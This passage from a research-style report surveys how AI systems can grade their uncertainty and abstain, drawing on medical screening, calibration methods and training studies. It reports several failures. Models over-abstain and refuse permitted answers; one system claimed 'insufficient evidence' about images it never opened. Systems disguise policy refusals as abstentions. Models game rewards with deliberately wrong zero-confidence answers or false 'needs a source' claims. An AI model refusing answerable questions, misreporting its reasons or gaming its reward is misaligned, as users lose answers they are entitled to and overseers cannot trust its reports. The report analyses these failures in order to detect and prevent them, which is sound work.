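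AEYE-DS, a 2022 device that Innolitics also lists, has the same three outputs. Incomplete results can be more common in ordinary clinics than in trials. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that IDx-DR couldn't analyze 7.8% of patients because images were missing, compared with 5.7% for RetCAD, a competing system. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, so it can exclude people for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as having only one eye. RetCAD accepts images of a single eye.

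Referring every patient with an incomplete result can also fill specialists' appointments with people referred mainly because their photographs were poor. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* describes a service in which clinicians, not software, read the eye photographs. They could read only 67.4% of them, and 54.9% of referrals were for patients with at least one eye that they couldn't assess.

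### Partial answers under a safety policy

OpenAI introduced a middle option for policy refusals in 2025. Its earlier model o3 had learned either to comply with a risky request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. When asked in technical-sounding language how to set off fireworks material from a distance, o3 gave full calculations, but it refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

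The researchers trained GPT-5 to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out instructions someone could act on, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. During part of the training, each response earns

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. With invented scores, a bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a safe, general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general answer.

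OpenAI had outside reviewers compare responses to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activities. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5 is newer and differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. In a fairer comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the gain in helpfulness was similar (53% vs. 30%) and the gain in safety was smaller (90% vs. 87%). *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives.

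The level of detail in a safe-completion depends on what the policy allows, not on how sure the model is. The model may know the full answer and still give a general one. A user who receives vague advice about mixing chemicals can't tell whether the model lacked information or withheld it, and adding detail to the question would help only if the model lacked information. A graded system should therefore put policy refusals in a separate category.

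### An illustrative scheme

The table illustrates how a developer could combine these elements with the five parts of a professional category. It is not an existing standard, and its percentages are invented.

| Category (the reason) | Entry rule | Risk range | Next step | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs information from the user | The system can name a missing fact that would change its answer | At least 80% answerable after the user replies | Ask for that fact | Share of replies that led to a definite answer |
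| Needs a source or tool | A named source or tool would settle the question, and the system has tried those it has | At least 80% answerable with the source | Obtain it, or tell the user where to look | Obtain the source for a sample of cases |
| Probable answer, check first | One answer has a 65–90% chance of being right | 65–90% right | Check it in a named place before acting | Check a sample, and track how often the system uses the category |
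| Undecided between named options | No option reaches 65%, but two to four together reach 90% | At least 90% of lists contain the right answer | Say what would distinguish the options | Share of lists with the right answer, and their average length |
| Not answerable by anyone | The system can say why nobody knows | At most 5% have an established answer | Say what is known and what would settle it | Experts look for answers to a sample |
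| Withheld by policy | A written rule forbids the answer | None | Name the rule and give whatever it permits | Reviewers compare a sample with the rule |

If the dog owner asks for a dose of prednisone without giving the dog's weight, the system would ask for the weight. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday belongs under "needs a source", because a record of the date exists even if none was in the model's training data. The question about Amelia Earhart's career in pastry doesn't belong in the table, because correcting a false premise is a definite answer.

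A system should look for information it can get before it calls a question undecided or unanswerable, just as an auditor must try other procedures before disclaiming an opinion. GPT-6 Astra answered "insufficient evidence" about satellite images it hadn't opened, and those answers would fail the entry rule for "needs a source or tool". The policy category has no risk range because a refusal should be the same whether or not the system knows the answer.

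A method from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, already makes part of this choice. Their example is a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has a different answer for the 1967 and 2016 films. The method works in four steps:

1. Ask the model several times for every plausible answer.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding the year of the film.
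3. Put each rewritten question to the model several times, and keep the answer only if the model reliably returns to it.
4. Abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask the user to clarify if several do.

In most of the researchers' tests, this method chose between answering, clarifying and abstaining better than the alternatives, including simply telling the model to choose. It was less good at finding the exact set of answers that GPT-5.5 knew, succeeding on only 19.9% of 1,000 ambiguous questions, although the researchers blame some of the errors on faulty reference answers.

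The method also can't catch an error that the model repeats consistently. If a model knows only the 2016 film, the method has it answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user meant. Tang and colleagues treat this as correct because the model has no alternative to offer. That reasonably describes the model, but it doesn't help a user who was asking about the 1967 film.

Entry rules also need to depend on the evidence and not on how the user phrases the question, just as a radiologist's choice of category should not depend on how insistent the patient sounds. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) kept the evidence the same and changed only a hint about the answer. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised the abstention rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss by 41 percentage points. A confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered the rate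 of Google's Gemma by 32 points. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, since insistent users asked the model to confirm a claim, and replying that it couldn't counted as abstention.

### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

Several entry rules depend on percentages, and a model's own confidence may be a poor guide to them. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets cut-offs using test questions with known answers. It suits the "undecided between named options" category, whose lists must contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

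Suppose a developer has 99 such questions and scores each right answer, giving higher scores to answers the model rated less likely. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system lists every option that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same mix as the 99, its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90 and appearing on the list. The model's scores don't have to be accurate for this to work, but poor scores will produce long lists.

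A system that gives one answer or none needs a different guarantee, about the share of its answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method for providing one. For each test question, the model produces an answer and an uncertainty score. In the paper's experiments, the score measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning. The developer marks the answers right or wrong, then tries different cut-offs for the score. A higher cut-off lets the system answer more questions but usually lets in more errors.

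If 400 answers fall below a cut-off and 20 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%. The true rate could be higher, because the 400 questions may have been unusually easy. The simpler of the two formulas that Dong and Shinnou use adds a safety margin:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n).

Here n is the number of answers below the cut-off and γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. With n = 400 and γ = 5%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points and the upper limit is 11.1%. A more exact formula gives an upper limit of about 7.2%. The developer picks the highest cut-off whose upper limit is within the target. If none qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

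Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. The proof corrects for this by fixing the list of cut-offs in advance and dividing γ by their number. The experiments tried every observed score as a cut-off without dividing γ, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. The table, which uses the more exact formula, shows the share of trivia questions that three older models answered.

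| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered, error limit 5% | Answered, error limit 10% | Answered, error limit 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 51.7% | 84.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

At the 5% limit, OpenChat answered more questions than Qwen2.5-14B even though it made more mistakes overall, presumably because its uncertainty scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, the method found no acceptable cut-off in 34 of 100 random splits of the data.

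The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including the times when it finds no cut-off, and the cut-offs it does find can be the result of chance. On a set of common-sense questions, the method found a cut-off for the model Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 attempts at the 5% limit, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the limit. A developer who obtains a cut-off only after repeated failures should distrust it.

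*COIN* (2025) sets cut-offs in much the same way, and *I-CALM* (2026) does so using the confidence the model itself reports. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) includes, for comparison, a cruder rule that accepts roughly the more certain half of the answers and does not control errors.

All the guaranteed methods assume that future questions resemble the test questions and that the model stays the same. The guarantee no longer holds when a developer updates the model or users start asking about something new. It also covers only the average error rate. A system that gets 5% of 900 geography questions and 40% of 100 drug-dose questions wrong has an overall error rate of 8.5%, which is within a 10% limit. The guarantee also depends on how the developer decided which answers were right. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording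 was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee covers similarity and not strictly truth.

### What a "check first" label is worth

An invented example shows when a graded answer is better than silence. A model receives 1,000 questions. Its accuracy is 95% on 600 of them, 70% on another 200 and 30% on the last 200, and it can tell which group a question belongs to. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and silence earns 0. The model can also label an answer "probable, check first". Checking takes 0.2 points from the user and always reveals whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, the user discards it and loses only the 0.2 points.

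| Questions | Plain answer | Silence | Labeled, everyone checks | Labeled, nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at 95% | 480 | 0 | 450 | 480 |
| 200 at 70% | −40 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| 200 at 30% | −360 | 0 | 20 | −360 |

The model earns 80 points if it answers every question and 480 if it answers only the 600 easiest. If it also gives labeled answers to the 200 questions in the 70% group, it earns 580 when every user checks them and 440 when none does. Each labeled answer adds 0.5 points on average if the user checks it and subtracts 0.2 if not, so giving these answers scores higher than withholding them only if more than two in seven users check.

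For the 30% group, about 95% of users would have to check. These questions fit the other categories better. If 100 of them lack a detail that the user can supply, and each request for it deducts 0.1 points, asking adds a net 70 points to the total when the model is then right 95% of the time.

More generally, if p is the chance that the answer is right, c the cost of a check, q the share of users who check and L the penalty for a wrong answer, a labeled answer earns on average

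p − qc − (1 − q)L(1 − p).

If half the users check, this is positive when p is above 64%. A check is worthwhile only if p is below about 93%, because above that the expected loss from errors is less than the 0.2 points deducted for checking. The illustrative scheme rounds these two figures to get its range of 65% to 90%. A larger deduction for checking would narrow the range, and a higher penalty would move it upward.

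Real checks are not perfect either. If users who check catch only 80% of the wrong answers, the total falls from 580 to 544. If they catch fewer than about 44%, silence is better than the label even when everyone checks. Users could easily catch fewer than that if they look up doubtful claims on websites that copied them from the same source.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

The eye-screening device meets most of the conditions a medical category needs to work. It screens for one disease with one type of camera, a patient without a result sees a specialist, and experts can later establish who had the disease. A general assistant, by contrast, may be asked about a lease, a rash, and then for a poem. If 70% of the answers it labels "probable" are right overall, accuracy could be 90% for leases and 40% for rashes, and the user wouldn't know.

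An AI system may also have no next step to recommend. A doctor can biopsy a suspicious lump, but no test will tell someone whether to move to another city, and a question about an obscure medieval village may have no better source than the one the model has already used. The biggest gap is in data on outcomes. Researchers could measure the cancer rate for "probably benign" mammograms because most women came back and clinics kept records. Someone who gets a probable answer from an assistant usually closes the window, and the developer never learns whether it was right. Test questions with known answers can fill part of this gap, but they may not resemble what people ask.

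A general assistant's "probable" category could therefore cover a wide range of probabilities and have no fixed next step, which would make it more like the "uncertain significance" category for genetic variants than the "probably benign" category for mammograms.

Developers have some advantages over hospitals. They can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers in a day, whereas Guyll and colleagues had to mail cartridge cases to 228 examiners. One audit also covers everyone who uses the same model. However, changes in wording can make a single model as inconsistent as a group of examiners.

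Narrow systems are a sensible place to start because their answers are easier to check. A programming assistant can run tests on its code, and a company can check a sample of its customer-service answers against its own documents. In a general assistant, "needs information from the user" is probably the easiest category to adopt, because it doesn't require a reliable probability and the user's reply quickly shows whether the missing fact was the problem.

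### More room for evasion

Extra categories give a system more ways to avoid giving a definite answer, as some firearms examiners do with "inconclusive". The worked example shows how hard this can be to detect. Suppose the model also puts "check first" on the 600 answers that are 95% right. The total falls only from 580 points to 550 if everyone checks, and it doesn't change if nobody does. Of the 800 answers now labeled "check first", 89% are right, which is still within the category's range of 65% to 90%. Yet the system no longer gives any plain answers. As with "probably benign" mammograms, an audit should therefore also track how often a system uses each category, perhaps with a cap.

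A system could also use an abstention category to hide a policy refusal, for example by reporting "needs a source" when it has the answer but a rule forbids giving it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines a similar response, "partial compliance", as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't mention any limits. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their wording, includes replies that never openly decline, leaving the reader to infer the refusal, and hedges that make a refusal sound less certain.

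OpenAI's safe-completions carry some of this risk. A refusal is supposed to include a reason, but the description of the general, partial answer has no such requirement. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question does explain what it leaves out. A developer could require this explanation in every partial answer and ask reviewers who can see the policy to check a sample.

Systems that can only answer or decline can also evade, because they can add any number of caveats to an answer. Like "cannot exclude malignancy", these caveats are too vague to audit. Named categories make evasion easier to find, but only if someone outside the product team counts how often each one is used. Without that audit, the objection is right, and a developer would do better to keep just three outputs: an answer, "I don't know" and "I'm not allowed to say".

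## Can a model be trained to grade its own uncertainty?

Researchers have trained language models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and to give each answer a confidence percentage that roughly matches how often they are right. The percentages are most accurate on the kinds of question used in training. Rewarding abstention too much can teach a model to stop answering. Nobody appears to have trained a model to choose among several reasons for not answering, each with its own probability and next step.

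### Confidence signals inside models

Training would be easier if models already had a usable measure of their own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for one in four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and worked in four steps:

1. They made the model answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They rescaled these probabilities, using a separate set of questions, to match how often the model was right.
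2. They added an option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did.
3. They altered the model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the model to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second step. Its confidence from the first step predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty or the wording of the questions did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

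In the third step, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it did so only weakly. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and took the difference. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions lowered the abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. This suggests that confidence helps determine whether Gemma abstains. However, the researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability Gemma gave to the abstention option, so the difference may also include a general tendency to abstain. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence.

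GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well when deciding whether to abstain. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Abstaining removed about 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 times what a right answer earns.

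GPT-4o also followed the stated thresholds loosely. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

Models also seem to detect missing facts. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, alone. The classifier scored 0.957 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's written reasoning identified the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. Much of the problem, then, is that models often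 answer even after detecting that facts are missing.

### Penalizing wrong answers in training

The simplest remedy would be to tell a model the penalty for a mistake. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this with 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They let the models abstain and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

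Whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0. Some newer models abstain far more, as ChatGPT Astra did on the Arctic questions, so this result may not describe the current leading models.

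Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training itself, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and adjusts so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Reinforced Hesitation gives

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
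- −L for a wrong answer.

A well-calibrated model earns the most under this reward by answering only above the L/(1 + L) threshold.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, using a separate copy of the model for each penalty. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was right 84% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and was right on 95% of the puzzles it answered. With a penalty of 10, it was right on more than 99% of those it answered, but abstained on nearly all the harder puzzles.

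When trained with a penalty of 20 points for each wrong answer, the model abstained on every puzzle. This was a training failure, not a sensible response to the penalty. Under that same penalty, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while always abstaining earns 0.

The likely cause is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, a weak model's attempts lose a lot of points, so abstaining tends to score best. Once every response is an abstention, they all earn the same score, and there is no better response to reinforce. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this point: its abstention rate on the easier puzzles reached 97% about 80 steps into training, then fell to 10% by step 300.

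The method also worked on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns below show scores calculated from the published results.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 1 | Score if it loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
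| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Each of the three models trained with these penalties was the best one for users with the same penalty, and the model trained with no penalty was best only when mistakes carried no penalty. A developer would presumably prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states. When the researchers trained a model to do this, changing the stated penalty moved its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a difference of 34 points between the separately trained copies.

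### Combining cautious and bold models

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the copies in a sequence. Each question goes first to the most cautious copy and, if that copy abstains, to the next most cautious, and so on down to the copy trained with no penalty. On the mathematics problems, the sequence got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the least cautious copy got 91.1% right, so the sequence nearly matched it with about a tenth as many attempts.

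The sequence loses most of its safety when the boldest copy answers whatever is left. If it stops before that copy, it gets 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as using only the copy trained with a penalty of 1. The sequence may be more useful for grading answers. On the logic puzzles, an answer from the most cautious copy was almost certainly right, while an answer that only the boldest copy would give was worth checking. A developer could measure how often each copy is right on the questions that reach it, then show users which copy answered or turn that into a label.

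The researchers also tried asking the same model again whenever it abstained. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% for the copy trained with a penalty of 1, and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining responses, mainly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. Nearly four fifths of the answers that replaced abstentions were therefore right, so many of those abstentions had been unnecessary at that penalty.

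*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward, with the penalty fixed at 1, to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with supporting documents. On new questions of this type, the original model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. Training with a reward that treated abstentions as wrong answers raised the share of right answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong. The TruthRL model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 24.0%. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

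### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-valued reward teaches a model when to answer, but users still don't learn how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is small when the model is confident and right, or doubtful and wrong.

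Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The true figure earns the most. In general, if p is the chance of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

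The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so overstating or understating it reduces the reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second property is easy to lose. If the reward were the Brier part alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods had this weakness, and they prove that adding a point for a right answer does not always fix it. It fails with the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, because that score has no upper limit on its penalty. Even with the added point, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is better than an honest attempt earns on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

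The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both from two thirds of the training questions. The table compares RLCR with the original model and with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

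| Model | Accuracy, same type of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On the type of question used in training, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On other subjects, the error was half that of the original model but still large. If a system of this kind labels an answer "75%, check first", the true chance that the answer is correct could easily be below 60%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

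RLCR's confidence scores were also only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time. After ordinary training, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

Asking the model to write about its doubts before stating its confidence also helped, but less than the reward did. Ordinary training with this step still had a calibration error of 34 points, compared with 9 for RLCR without it.

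Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on competition mathematics by having an RLCR-style model answer only when its confidence was above the threshold. It did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when mistakes carried no penalty and worse when they did. If a developer knows the penalty in advance, training for it directly seems better. But a single model that states its confidence can serve users with different penalties, which Reinforced Hesitation could not yet do well.

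### Instructions without retraining

Many developers use a model they can't retrain. *I-CALM* describes how to improve such a model's abstention through instructions alone. The instructions require the model to state its confidence and tell it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. They also give it five principles, such as treating all topics with humility and making no assumptions without evidence.

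To check whether the model was abstaining on the right questions, the researchers added a second stage in which it had to give its best guess on each question it had declined to answer. They then calculated a targeting score, which is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the effect of removing each part of GPT-5 mini's instructions on a test that includes many obscure facts.

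| Instructions | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without announced points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Announced points and principles both made the model more selective. Stating its confidence kept it from abstaining too broadly. With all three parts, it withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

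The size of the reward for abstaining mattered much more than the size of the penalty. This may help explain why the models did not respond to penalties of up to 100 points in the test by Mohamadi and colleagues, where abstaining earned nothing. The questions also differed. A model that gets most school mathematics problems right may be poor at predicting which ones it will miss, whereas an obscure birthplace is easier to recognize as unknown.

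GPT-5 mini still didn't follow the announced points closely. They imply answering only above 70% confidence, but just 64% of its answers were right.

A simpler method did slightly better for this model. Asking for its confidence and keeping the 56% of answers it was most confident in gave a targeting score of 0.48. The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% over this method across three models, but most of that comes from Llama 3 8B, where the score rose from 0.28 to 0.49. Simpler instructions can also fail badly, as when Llama was told only to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain and answered 0.2% of the questions.

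### Learning from one question or from comparisons

Instructions affect a model only while they are in the prompt. Li and Gu found a way to make the effect permanent with few resources. They instructed a frozen copy of a model to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest. They then trained the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities.

The training set was a single problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the problem omits the price before that. The model generated 32 responses to it at each of ten training steps.

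On 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science, Qwen3-8B's success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.8% to 85.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 92.1% to 89.1%. The model handled about 154 more unanswerable questions properly and answered about 10 fewer answerable ones correctly. The gain disappeared when the researchers put the missing price back into the payphone problem and trained on that version.

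Training made Qwen3-4B more likely to act on the gaps it identified in its reasoning. After identifying a gap, it gave an unsupported answer in 4.5% of cases, down from 42.7% before training. The classifier that read the model's internal activity worked equally well before and after training, so the model had not become better at detecting gaps.

The choice of example matters. The payphone problem gave the best result of the missing-fact problems tested, and two others gave almost no improvement. The method also requires a model that already responds to the instruction. Longer training made models abstain more often on hard science questions that did have answers.

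In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a less direct approach. Before the usual mathematics training, they taught models to compare two written solutions to the same problem and decide which was more trustworthy, or whether both were good or both bad. A larger model supplied the verdicts for about 70,000 comparisons. They wanted to improve the models' judgment of their own reasoning without teaching them any particular way of declining to answer.

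For a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised average mathematics accuracy from 67.2% to 69.4%. Without an instruction to abstain, the model declined 51.8% of the AbstentionBench questions that it should have declined, compared with 45.2% for a model that skipped the comparisons. It still answered nearly half of those questions.

The comparisons also helped preserve abstention during later training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics cut appropriate abstention in a small Llama model by 17 percentage points, but by only 7 points when the comparisons came first.

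### New subjects and lost answers

The tendency to abstain seems to carry over to new subjects better than accurate probabilities do. Li and Gu's payphone problem improved abstention on history and graduate-level science. *I-CALM* gave the best targeting in 14 of 15 model-test combinations, but all the tests used short factual questions. By contrast, RLCR's calibration error rose from 3 points to 21 when the subject changed.

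In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues tested their model on school mathematics, which was not in its training. It got slightly more problems right than the original model and fewer wrong, and abstained on only 2.7%. But on a set of difficult multi-step factual questions, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, that scores slightly worse than never answering.

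The methods vary a lot in how many right answers they gave up for each wrong answer they avoided. The last column of this table, calculated from the published results, shows this number. A method improves the total score if its number is smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Method | Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
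|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o | 64% → 30% | 36% → 13% | 1.5 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 1 | Qwen3.5-4B | 89% → 88% | 11% → 6% | 0.2 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 10 | Qwen3.5-4B | 89% → 63% | 11% → 3% | 3.0 |
| TruthRL, compared with ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 57% | 40% → 19% | 0.2 |
| *I-CALM* | GPT-5 mini | 45% → 36% | 52% → 20% | 0.3 |

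The methods can't be ranked from these figures, because the tests differ and wrong answers are easier to reduce when a model starts with more of them. The figures do suggest that moderate penalties remove many errors while losing few correct answers, and that each further reduction loses more. Most of the trained models were small (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), and the leading companies don't publish the rewards they use.

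### More than one reason

Nearly all of this work trains a single kind of abstention. The closest to an exception is a comparison model that Li and colleagues trained on about 23,000 unanswerable problems, labeled "I don't know" or "contradiction", and 57,000 answerable ones. It abstained on more of the questions that called for abstention than their own model did. But at 14 billion parameters, its accuracy on answerable questions was only 76.7%, compared with 85.2% for their own model, and with an instruction to abstain the gap grew to 16 points. The comparison counts both labels as abstention, so it doesn't show whether the model chose the right one.

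Mohamadi and colleagues describe another method, Abstain-R1, which rewards a model for abstaining on questions that lack necessary information and for correctly stating what is missing. Such an abstention is close to the "needs information from the user" category, and it gives the user a reason and an obvious next step. RLCR supplies a probability but no reason, and Li and colleagues object that a low confidence figure often amounts to a warning the user can't act on. A developer could try combining the two methods, but a reward that covers several categories can fail in more ways.

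### When abstention becomes a hiding place

A reward for abstaining raises the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. If an abstention earns r points, the threshold becomes

(L + r)/(1 + L).

Wei and colleagues tested this by setting r at 0.5 with a penalty of 1, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. Abstention rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 56.6% to about 50.5%. The researchers call this excessive abstention, which is correct if a wrong answer loses 1 point. If it loses 3 points, the more cautious model scores slightly better. Whether a model abstains too often therefore depends on what its users lose from a wrong answer, which a developer has to decide before choosing the reward.

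A small change in the reward can have a large effect on how often a model answers. The invented model from the "check first" example is 95% accurate on 600 questions, 70% on 200 and 30% on 200, and it loses 3 points for each wrong answer. If "needs a source" earns 0.5 points, the threshold for answering is 87.5% and the model still answers the 600 easiest questions. If the label earns 0.85, the threshold is just over 96% and the model does best by answering nothing. Its training reward rises to 850 points, even though its users get no answers.

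Using several categories adds another problem. If "needs a source" earns 0.3 and "not answerable by anyone" earns 0, a model will learn to claim that it needs a source even when none exists. The reward should therefore depend on whether the case meets the category's entry rule. For "needs information from the user", a developer could give the points only if the fact the model named was missing and the model could answer once it had that fact. For "probable answer", the Brier reward already does something similar, because it is lower when the stated probability is wrong.

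Tests can reveal whether a model is withholding answers it knows, even when its error rate looks good. The most direct is the forced guess in *I-CALM*, where the model must answer the questions it had declined. This resembles asking a forensic examiner to choose after reporting "inconclusive". GPT-5 mini was right on about 64% of the questions it chose to answer and about 20% of those it declined, so most of its abstentions were justified. If the two figures were similar, the model would be withholding answers for no good reason. A tester should also compare the accuracy of the guesses with the model's accuracy before training, since a model that had learned to guess wrong deliberately would appear to abstain perfectly.

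Testing a model on a new subject can expose problems that don't appear on the subject it was trained on. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it repeatedly got wrong. On factual questions like those in its training, the R-Tuning model got 48.4% right, about the same as the original model. On school mathematics, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model.

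Paired questions, like the paired tasks for AI agents, show whether a model responds to a missing fact or only to the style of the question. Testers should also leave out any reminder that abstention is allowed, for the same reason that the Houston laboratory hid its test cases among normal work. Li and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for abstaining. The model declined 72% of the questions it should have declined when the prompt mentioned abstention, and 48% when the prompt did not.

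## Do people act better on a graded answer than on a refusal?

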